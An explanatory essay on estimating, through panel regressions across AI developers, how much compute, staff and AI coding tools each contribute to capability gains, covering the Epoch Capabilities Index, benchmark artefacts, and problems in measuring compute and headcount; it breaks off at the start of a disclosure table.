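# Comparing AI developers to estimate what compute, staff and AI tools contribute to progress

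## Why comparing AI developers might separate compute, staff and AI assistance

AI developers are the companies and research groups that train large AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They need researchers and engineers, as well as computing power (compute) to run experiments and then train the models they release. They also use ideas shared across the field. Recently they have come to rely on AI systems for a growing part of their research, mainly coding agents (programs that write, run and correct code with little supervision). Any of these can make the next model better, and the question is how much each one contributes.

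How much compute, staff and AI tools each contribute to AI progress matters for forecasts and, lately, for company rules. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rulebook. Anthropic crosses the threshold when overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the highest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the plausible causes include AI doing the research, not just faster growth in compute or other inputs. Measuring the speedup is already hard, and the rule also requires judging whether AI plausibly caused it.

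### Why one company's history, or the industry's, is not enough

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report that accompanies the model, said the company's capability trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. Anthropic wrote that it could not explain the change from the slope alone. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, done without much help from the AI models of the time.

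A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks on the same problem between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence the team found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. According to Lorica's summary of the public findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other labs.

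*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the 80% figure. Researchers whom AI makes faster have more ideas to test, so their employer has a strong reason to increase their compute for experiments in the same proportion. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45, and this puts AI's share below half. If AI use and research compute did rise together, Anthropic's own history has no period in which one changed without the other, so the split depends on the formula the analyst assumes.

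Industry-wide totals can't separate the effects of compute and staff if both grow at the same steady rate. Suppose the industry triples both every year, which is close to the growth figures that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The logarithms of compute and staff then rise by the same amount each year, and anything else that grows steadily, such as the stock of shared ideas, rises in step with them. If capability rises 8 points a year, the data fit equally well whether compute accounts for all 8 points, staff does, or the two share them in any proportion. Ten more years of the same growth would not resolve the ambiguity.

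*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem with existing estimates of the return to research effort, or how strongly software improves as research effort grows. Those estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some of the progress attributed to software may have come from compute, or may not have happened without it, so Chan and colleagues expect this confounding to bias the estimates upwards.

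### The panel regression

In a given year, one AI developer may buy chips much faster than it hires, while another does the reverse. A panel, which is a dataset that follows several developers over several periods, records these differences. An analyst can use it to compare developers within the same year, when they all had access to roughly the same public knowledge, and to compare each developer with its own past.

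The standard tool is a regression, a formula whose unknown numbers the analyst chooses so that it fits the data as closely as possible. In words, capability equals a developer effect, plus a period effect, plus the contributions of compute, staff and AI tool use, plus an error. In symbols, for developer *i* in period *t*:

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + pₜ + b₁ log₂ Cᵢₜ + b₂ log₂ Sᵢₜ + b₃ Uᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Y is the capability score of the developer's best model, C is the developer's compute, S is its staff, and U is some measure of how heavily its researchers use AI tools. The developer effect a is a constant for each developer. It captures whatever makes that developer's models consistently better or worse than those of others with the same measured inputs, such as a long-standing advantage in data or engineering. The period effect p is a constant for each period and captures progress common to all developers, such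 as a published training method that they all adopt at once. The error e covers everything else. The logarithms are to base 2, so b₁ is the number of points that doubling compute adds when the other terms stay fixed, and b₂ is the same for staff.

No developer publishes enough data to fill in every term. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the closest large-scale attempt in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collecting 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, on the logarithm of training compute, with effects for the main developers and for three periods. Their equation has no term for staff or AI tools, so whatever they contributed is included in the developer effects, the period effects or the error.

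### Elasticity, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Economists measure the strength of an input by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If output is proportional to compute to the power 0.5, the elasticity is 0.5, and 1% more compute gives about 0.5% more output. On a graph of output against compute with logarithmic axes, the elasticity is the slope of the line.

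A percentage change in a benchmark index has no natural meaning, so Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. An elasticity is then a number of index points per unit of log input. Across models, they estimate a slope of about 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or roughly 4.5 points per doubling. Because this estimate comes from comparing models with different amounts of compute, it does not by itself separate the effect of compute from the other advantages of the companies that could afford it.

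Researchers and AI tools raise capability less directly, mostly by finding better training methods and data, which reduce the compute a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if this year's developers can match last year's model with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. They note that the training time needed to match the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

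An analyst can look for such gains by holding capability fixed and seeing how far the compute requirement falls, or by holding compute fixed and seeing how far capability rises. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried the fixed-capability method directly on pairs of models and found that the compute requirement fell 2-fold to 400-fold per year, with a median around 10-fold. They had few usable pairs and called the method quite unreliable.

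Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it puts hardware and ideas on one scale. A developer that uses four times as much compute, with methods three times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute. Mertens and colleagues use the concept to convert their period effects into equivalent increases in compute. In their regression, a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the transformed test score, and belonging to the last period instead of the first adds 0.692. Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.877, and 10 to the power 0.877 is about 7.5. Shared progress over the period therefore raised the score as much as a roughly 7.5-fold increase in training compute would have.

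The multiplication assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some methods do not. In a 2026 essay on software progress for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer with more compute gains more from such a method, so a single number cannot describe how much of the gain comes from the method and how much from the compute.

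Timing also matters because new researchers add to the rate at which methods improve, and a team that doubles in December has had little time to improve anything by January. In the growth models that Cunningham and colleagues use, efficiency and research effort settle into a fixed relation only when both grow steadily. A regression of this year's capability on this year's staff assumes that relation holds, so it is less reliable when a company hires in bursts.

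### Three imaginary labs

A small example shows how comparison does the work. Three labs report what happened to them over one year:

| Lab | Doublings of compute | Doublings of staff | Gain in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Because the table records changes, the developer effects have dropped out: a constant advantage is the same at the start and the end of the year. Three unknowns remain, namely the points per doubling of compute (b₁), the points per doubling of staff (b₂) and the gain common to all labs (p), which is the change in the period effect. The labs give three equations:

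2b₁ + b₂ + p = 10

b₁ + b₂ + p = 6

b₁ + 2b₂ + p = 7

Lab A doubled its compute one more time than Lab B and gained 4 more points. The labs are otherwise the same, so a doubling of compute is worth 4 points. Labs B and C differ only by one doubling of staff and 1 point, so a doubling of staff is worth 1 point. Lab B's 6 points therefore consist of 4 from compute, 1 from staff and 1 that every lab received. A doubling of staff is worth a quarter of a doubling of compute, or about 19% more effective compute.

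An observer with only the industry average would see 1⅓ doublings of compute, 1⅓ doublings of staff and a gain of 7⅔ points. The correct solution fits those averages, but so does one in which each doubling of compute adds 5 points and staff adds nothing, or the reverse.

The three equations do not include AI tools. If all the labs increased their use of coding agents by the same amount, the agents' contribution is part of the common 1 point, along with that of shared ideas. Separating the two requires a lab whose use of agents grew by a different amount. Suppose lab D doubled its compute and staff once each, as B did, but handed far more of its research work to agents and gained 8 points, 2 more than B. Those 2 points would measure the effect of the extra AI use.

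### Conditions for reading the numbers as causes

The arithmetic is sound for any table of this shape, but whether a developer would actually gain 4 points by doubling its compute depends on five conditions.

A point of measured output must represent the same amount of capability at every lab. Anthropic calculates an internal version of the ECI from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, and warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A constant offset between two labs' scales would not bias the estimates, because the developer effect would absorb it. But if each point represented less capability on one lab's scale, that lab's inputs would look more productive than they are.

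Inputs also have to be comparable. Total headcount includes people who do no research, and Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of compute for several large proprietary models. Here too, a distortion does harm only if it changes over time, for example because a company hires mostly salespeople for a year. If a company always counts twice as many people as its rivals would, that only adds a constant to the logarithm of its headcount.

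Input choices must be unrelated to hidden quality. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that labs choose how far to scale after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If better methods lead a lab to scale up, the regression attributes part of the methods' effect to the inputs. Suppose lab A bought its extra chips because it had found a training method worth 2 points. Doubling compute would then really be worth 2 points, but the table would still give 4. The bias can also run the other way, since a lab with better methods may already be winning and have less reason to scale.

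Whitfill simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and release dates of real models and a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year. When hidden quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, the estimated rate was 16.5%; with a correlation of −0.5, it was 93%. The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill allowed quality to vary, but the possible error is clearly large. Ho's earlier work had treated software quality as equal across labs at any one time. In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho concedes that this was "clearly false" and that the objection is potentially devastating. Developer effects partly address the objection by removing advantages that last through the whole panel, but they cannot remove the effect of a breakthrough that arrives in the same year as the chips.

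The comparison assumes that one lab's work does not change another lab's results. If lab C's gain came partly from copying lab A, the regression attributes A's discovery to C's staff. If an idea reaches every lab at once, its effect is counted in the period effect, and the estimate understates how much the research contributed to the field. Staff who change employers spread ideas in both of these ways.

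The inputs also have to vary independently enough of each other. If all three labs had doubled compute and staff exactly once, their equations would have been identical, and b₁ could not have been separated from b₂. In the table, the estimated value of staff depends entirely on the difference between C and B. A one-point measurement error that put C's gain at 8 would raise the estimated value of doubling staff from 1 point to 2 and reduce the estimated common gain to zero.

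## What counts as a developer's capability output

Published capability scores can shift by a point or more even when the models stay the same, which is enough to change the result of the three-lab example. Analysts also have to choose what to measure. The main options are the score on one benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the efficiency of the developer's methods.

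### Four ways to score a developer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is normally the percentage it gets right. Each benchmark can distinguish models only over a limited range of capability. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Strong models similarly bunch together near 100% on easy benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to reach that ceiling within one to three years, so a panel covering five years can't rely on a single benchmark.

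An index gets around the ceiling by linking old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones through the models that took both.

METR's time horizon measures capability in a more familiar unit, human working time. Testers record how long each task takes a person, then find the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 50%. The index and the time horizon largely agree. In the *Rosetta Stone* data, the capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

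An analyst can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly from test scores. Two labs rarely reach exactly the same score, so comparing the compute they used isn't enough. The analyst also has to assume how many points each doubling of compute adds and subtract that contribution. Any error in this assumption becomes an error in the efficiency estimate.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index rests on one formula:

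expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Moving from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a machine-learning test.

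The 2025 paper fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It adjusted every capability, difficulty and slope together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The fit used no information about release dates, compute or developers. If the index already assumed a link between compute and capability, a regression that used it to estimate that link would be circular.

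The scores alone do not fix a scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. The paper set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is one-twentieth of the gap between those two models.

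In November 2026, Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version of the ECI, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

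The new formula cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI lowers such scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the index depends on this cut-off. With ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 22. A model's other scores reduce this effect, but the choice of cut-off could still change the estimate for a model with several perfect scores.

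Epoch AI describes the index's scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals. If a point near the top of the scale represents less capability than a point lower down, the leading labs' inputs look more productive than those of smaller labs.

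### How little the leaders differ

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By late October, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. A week later Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had matched that score.

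These gaps are small compared with growth over time. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 by definition, so the frontier rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, reported by Tech Jack Solutions, was 15.5 points a year. At either rate, Google's 3-point gap in October was about two months of progress.

Period effects remove the growth that all developers share, so a regression restricted to the leaders relies on differences of this size. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of 4.5 points per doubling of compute, so a 3-point difference corresponds to about 1.6 times as much compute. If an outside estimate of one lab's training compute were off by that factor, the error would be enough to hide a 3-point gap or create a false one.

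A model's score can also change after it joins the index, because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly and new results can move old scores. Between September and October, GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166. The period effect would absorb the 2 points that both models gained, but not Astra's extra point, which widened the gap between them from 2 points to 3.

### Specialisation

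GPT-6 Astra had a 2-point lead overall in September, but it trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, scoring 164 to Fable's 167. On maths it set a record of 170. Two months later, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found much the same profile in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which they ranked first across 11 professional and technical fields but called bad at software engineering.

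Anthropic has long had the opposite profile. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the coding advantage in most generations of Claude. The *Rosetta Stone* paper also cites an analysis in which two components explained most of the variation in benchmark scores. The larger component resembled general capability. The analyst called the other "Claudiness", which meant being strong at code but weak at vision and maths.

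If a lab specialises in one area, its general score depends on which benchmarks the index includes. If the choice of benchmarks lowers the lab's score by the same amount every year, the developer effect absorbs the difference. A change in what the lab specialises in is harder to correct for. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had maths scores within a point of their general scores, a smaller gap than earlier Claude models had. If Anthropic achieved this by moving researchers to maths, using an index with more maths benchmarks would give a larger estimated return to the same researchers.

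Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales each domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Using its software-engineering score as the output therefore lets an analyst compare labs within that domain, but doesn't show whether a year of extra compute advanced coding faster than maths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* preserves the differences between skills by estimating four for each model instead of one, but the analyst must then explain four outputs using the same few developers.

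### Training on test-like tasks

A lab can raise its scores by training on tasks that resemble the tests, without ever using the test questions. This is legitimate and partly unavoidable, because developers choose training data partly by checking what improves benchmark results. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures the effect of this in 56 models with known training compute. At equal compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by 19 on GSM8K, a school maths test.

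The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for maths. The newer models' advantage fell to half a percentage point on both tests. Giving the extra training only to older models recreated the gap, with gains of about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on maths. Better preparation for the format of the tests mostly explained the apparent two years of progress in methods. The same adjustment removed the apparent advantage of some model families over others.

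A panel regression would attribute the score gains from this preparation to whatever input grew alongside it. If a lab hires 200 people and assigns many of them to produce test-like training data, the estimated value of staff rises even if users notice little improvement. Averaging over 41 benchmarks dilutes the effect of preparing for any one of them, but a lab can prepare for the common formats at once. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overestimate the capability of models whose developers optimise for benchmarks.

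Giving each model the same extra training requires access to its weights or to a fine-tuning service, so outsiders can rarely apply this correction to the best closed models. Hidden tests are an alternative. Linford (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* that the testing company Artificial Analysis moved 60% of its index out of public view in October. Hidden questions prevent memorisation, but a developer can still train on the same type of task.

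Another check is to give models real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

### Unreleased models and release dates

Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public and offers vetted groups a near-identical model, Mythos 5.2, without the same safeguards (Linford 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*), so the public model's score is a reasonable guide to both. Stronger models that a company keeps internal are harder to measure. In November, a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum-computing conjecture from 2008 (Linford 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*). Anthropic's compute and staff produced that model, so it belongs in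 the company's output, but it has no public index score.

Holding models back doesn't bias the estimates if every lab's public score trails its internal one by the same amount. But if one lab doubles its compute, gains 5 points internally and releases nothing, its measured output stays flat and the regression underestimates how much compute contributes.

Ordinary release delays have a similar effect. Compute and staff are measured as yearly flows, while output is usually measured as the score of the best model released so far. That score stays level between releases and then jumps, and it reflects chips and research that the lab used months earlier.

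Even the release date can be ambiguous. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to everyone on 13 October. Argon scored 9 points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google had released in early September. In a quarterly panel, that gain belongs to the third quarter if partner releases count, and otherwise to the fourth. At 4.5 points per doubling of compute, the gain is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute.

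A steady delay is less serious. Suppose a lab's compute doubles every year and its best public model reflects the compute of six months ago. The analyst overstates the relevant compute by half a doubling, and the developer effect absorbs this constant error. But if the lab speeds up to three doublings a year, the overstatement grows to one and a half doublings. The regression then counts an extra doubling that has not yet affected the public model, which lowers the estimated value of compute. Matching each model to earlier inputs would correct this, but the right delay differs between labs and between compute and staff.

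### What the choice does to a coefficient

Some choices about how to scale a capability index don't affect the comparison between inputs. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had set GPT-5 at 170 instead, every gap between models would be twice as large, and so would every coefficient, but a doubling of staff would still be worth the same fraction of a doubling of compute.

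If capability is measured with a single benchmark, the estimated effect of compute depends on which benchmark is used and how high models already score. If doubling compute adds 4.5 index points, a model at 50% on ARC-AGI rises to 72%, but one at 95% rises only to 98%. On WeirdML, the same gain lifts a model from 50% to 59%. A regression on raw percentages could therefore find that compute matters less for leading labs simply because their scores are near the maximum.

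The time horizon can be measured in hours or as the logarithm of hours. Combining 4.5 points per doubling of compute with 5 points per doubling of the horizon gives an elasticity of about 0.9, so doubling compute makes the horizon about 1.9 times as long. That adds less than one hour for a lab that starts at one hour and nearly nine hours for a lab that starts at ten. A regression on hours would therefore make the leading lab's compute look ten times as productive as the other lab's.

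When output is measured as algorithmic efficiency, a wrong assumption about how much compute raises scores can make labs with identical methods look different. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 4.5 points, so a lab with four times as much compute as another scores 9 points higher. An analyst who assumes 3 points per doubling would attribute only 6 of those points to compute and the other 3, equivalent to one more doubling, to better methods. The larger lab then appears twice as efficient, and if it also employs more people, the regression attributes the difference to them.

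The choice of domain can even determine whether compute appears to help or hurt. Suppose GPT-6 Astra had used twice the compute of Fable 5.1 and the two labs had been alike in every other measured input. Doubling compute would then appear to add 2 points to September's general scores but subtract 3 from the software-engineering scores. Developer effects could adjust for Anthropic's lasting emphasis on code, but only if the panel follows both labs long enough to distinguish a lasting emphasis from one good release.

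## What counts as compute and staff, and how unequal disclosure distorts the estimates

Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 1.6 to 4.5, depending on the measure. Its spending on compute for research and training grew by a factor of 1.6, from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, and its total cloud computing bill by 2.4, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion. The electrical capacity of the data centres it used grew by a factor of 3.2, from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, and their processing power by 4.5, from the equivalent of roughly 385,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, to 1.74 million. The $5 billion figure is from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), and the other figures are from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

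The factors differ partly because newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar, and partly because OpenAI gave customers a larger share of its compute. Two of the measures are also annual totals, while the other two are year-end figures. If a regression attributed a 10-point gain in capability to this growth alone, the estimated effect of doubling compute would be 4.6 points using the chip count and 14.7 points using research and training spending.

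### Research, final training and customers

AI developers use compute mainly for final training runs, research and serving customers (inference). Final training runs produce the models that developers release. Research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. R&D compute covers both final training runs and research.

The regression should treat compute differently depending on its use. Compute for the final training run raises capability directly, while research compute raises it by finding better methods. Compute for serving customers brings in money but does little to improve the next model. A regression on total compute will therefore underestimate the contribution of research at any lab where compute for serving customers is growing faster than compute for research.

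Denain and Wu estimated how R&D compute divides between final runs and everything else. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu matched a year of this spending to the models released in a year-long window starting one quarter later, since a company pays for a model's development before releasing it.

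Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of each final run. They divided the run's number of operations by the number a chip performs in an hour to get chip-hours, then multiplied by an hourly rent. A chip's actual speed is its maximum speed times its utilisation, the share of that maximum it achieves in practice. They assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for most training and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $2.2 million. Across both ranges, the cost varies from $1.2 million to $5.6 million, so they drew 50,000 random combinations of values to include this uncertainty in their estimates.

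Final runs came to 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. All three figures are very uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share is 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is too low, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the research behind them. The essay also puts utilisation during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, at 5–20% in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. The lower range would make that stage roughly three times as expensive.

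Even allowing for large errors, final training runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending at all three companies. A panel that uses only training compute, as the regression by Mertens and colleagues did, therefore leaves out most of that spending. This matters little if final runs stay a constant share of each lab's R&D compute, because the developer effect absorbs the difference. But if a lab moves chips from experiments to a bigger final run, its training compute rises while its total R&D compute stays the same, and the two measures give different estimates of what the lab gained from its spending.

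Spending is also an imperfect measure of operations. Experiments fail, wait in queues and need debugging, so they usually leave chips idle for longer than a final run does. The final runs' share of operations would therefore be higher than Denain and Wu's percentages, which are based on spending. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers fees to outside computing services but leaves out hardware that Z.ai owns.

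The split between R&D and serving customers varies just as much. Epoch AI used press reports and the two Hong Kong prospectuses to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, making R&D 60% of the total. The same calculation gives 79% for MiniMax and 95% for Z.ai. OpenAI's R&D share fell from about 74% in 2024 to half in 2025. Coding agents make the two uses even harder to separate, because the agents a lab's own researchers use may run on the same chips as the ones it sells.

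### Chips owned, rented and rented out

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own a great deal, but their AI labs get only part of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts chips by who uses them. At the end of 2025, Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, nearly three times what OpenAI used. But some of those chips were not yet running, and Google's cloud customers, search and advertising used many of the others. Epoch AI's median estimate for use by Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, is the equivalent of 1.58 million H100s, slightly below its estimate for OpenAI.

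Some AI developers' chips are used by their competitors. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the Colossus 1 data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. In 2026 it rented the whole site to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An analyst who counted chips by owner would credit SpaceXAI with compute that Anthropic was using to train and run its models. The analyst would also misjudge how much each company's compute had grown, because SpaceXAI had used the site itself the year before.

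Chip counts also don't measure how well a developer uses its chips. Parekh, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, relays a report that Colossus 1 ran at 11% utilisation while it trained SpaceXAI's Grok models, compared with 40% or more at other developers. If that is right, a chip there did about a quarter as much work as a chip elsewhere, and a regression on chip counts would make SpaceXAI's compute look unproductive when the problem was how the company ran its chips.

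Developers also account differently for sales of their models through cloud providers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models on their clouds, and Anthropic books all of that revenue and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20% of the revenue from similar sales by Microsoft and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's own treatment and estimates that the choice of treatment may change the totals by 10–25%.

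Future commitments are a poor substitute for any of these measures. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at $637 billion, while Parekh (2026) counted about $800 billion from the same prospectus. Fried's total probably excludes the five-year leases on Google-designed chips that Parekh lists, since their $161 billion value is close to the difference. Both totals include spending years in the future. The contracts require Anthropic to make minimum payments even if it leaves the capacity idle, and either side can cancel the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice.

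### Headcount, researchers and talent

Companies and newspapers usually give total headcount, but an analyst wants the number of people who work on improving the models. Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000 while its researchers go from 500 to 750. Headcount has risen by 1.6 doublings and research staff by 0.6. If the new researchers raised capability by 2 points, doubling the researchers adds 3.4 points, but a regression on headcount would give only 1.3 points per doubling.

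Even total headcount is uncertain. For OpenAI, press reports and market-research firms such as LeadIQ and RocketReach gave similar numbers until the end of 2023, but after that the press figures were about half as high. The market-research firms don't publish their methods, and nobody has explained the gap. The developer effect cannot correct for it, because it opened partway through the period that a panel would cover. After 2023, the market-research series has about one more doubling of OpenAI's staff than the press series. For Anthropic, the press figures were also lower, but the gap was narrowing, so the press series shows faster growth.

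Analysts sometimes try to estimate headcount from revenue per employee. Fried reported $6.6 million per employee for Anthropic, based on 12 months of revenue and the latest annual headcount. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gave roughly $14 million in May. Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that the result depends on which months the analyst uses. If Fried's 12 months ended in June 2026, revenue was about $19.7 billion, which implies about 3,000 employees. If they ended in September, as the article's wording suggests, the same ratio implies at least 5,000.

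Payroll partly reflects the quality of staff, since companies pay better researchers more, but it can also rise when the team hasn't changed. MiniMax reported staff costs of $48 million for the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai reported $72 million for the first half of the year. These sums include pay in shares, whose cost to the company can rise with its valuation even if nobody joins or works harder. Competition for talent can also raise payroll. Meta spent $15 billion in 2025 on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and offered other researchers enormous pay packages. A rival that had to raise salaries to keep its own people would record a larger staff input with the same team.

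Job advertisements may help separate researchers from other staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes how Epoch AI now archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings every day. These postings show which roles a company wants to fill, but one advertisement can cover many hires, and some of the most sought-after researchers never apply through one.

### How fast the inputs grow

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's accounts support the fourfold estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, which is 3.8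 times as much.

The growth is uneven within the year. Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $5.6 billion in total. The third quarter's figure was almost 80% higher, whereas steady fourfold annual growth would have produced a rise of 41%. Since capability responds to compute with a delay, quarterly panel data would show a jump in compute with little matching gain in capability.

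Anthropic's fourfold growth in compute is two doublings a year and OpenAI's threefold growth is 1.6, a difference of about 0.4 doublings. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 4.5 index points per doubling, so that difference corresponds to 1.9 points a year. Headcounts in press reports imply that staff grew 1.7-fold a year at OpenAI and threefold at Anthropic, a difference of 0.8 doublings. Because Anthropic was expanding faster in both compute and staff, a comparison of these two companies alone could not separate the benefits of the two.

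These rates are not a good proxy for the growth of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Spending can grow more slowly than the number of operations because chips became cheaper per operation over that time.

### What each developer discloses

The table shows the main evidence on each developer by type of source. "Estimate" is Epoch AI's median figure for chips in use in December 2025, in H100 equivalents. A dash means there is no staff figure comparable with the others.

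| Developer | Compute | Staff |
|---|---|---|
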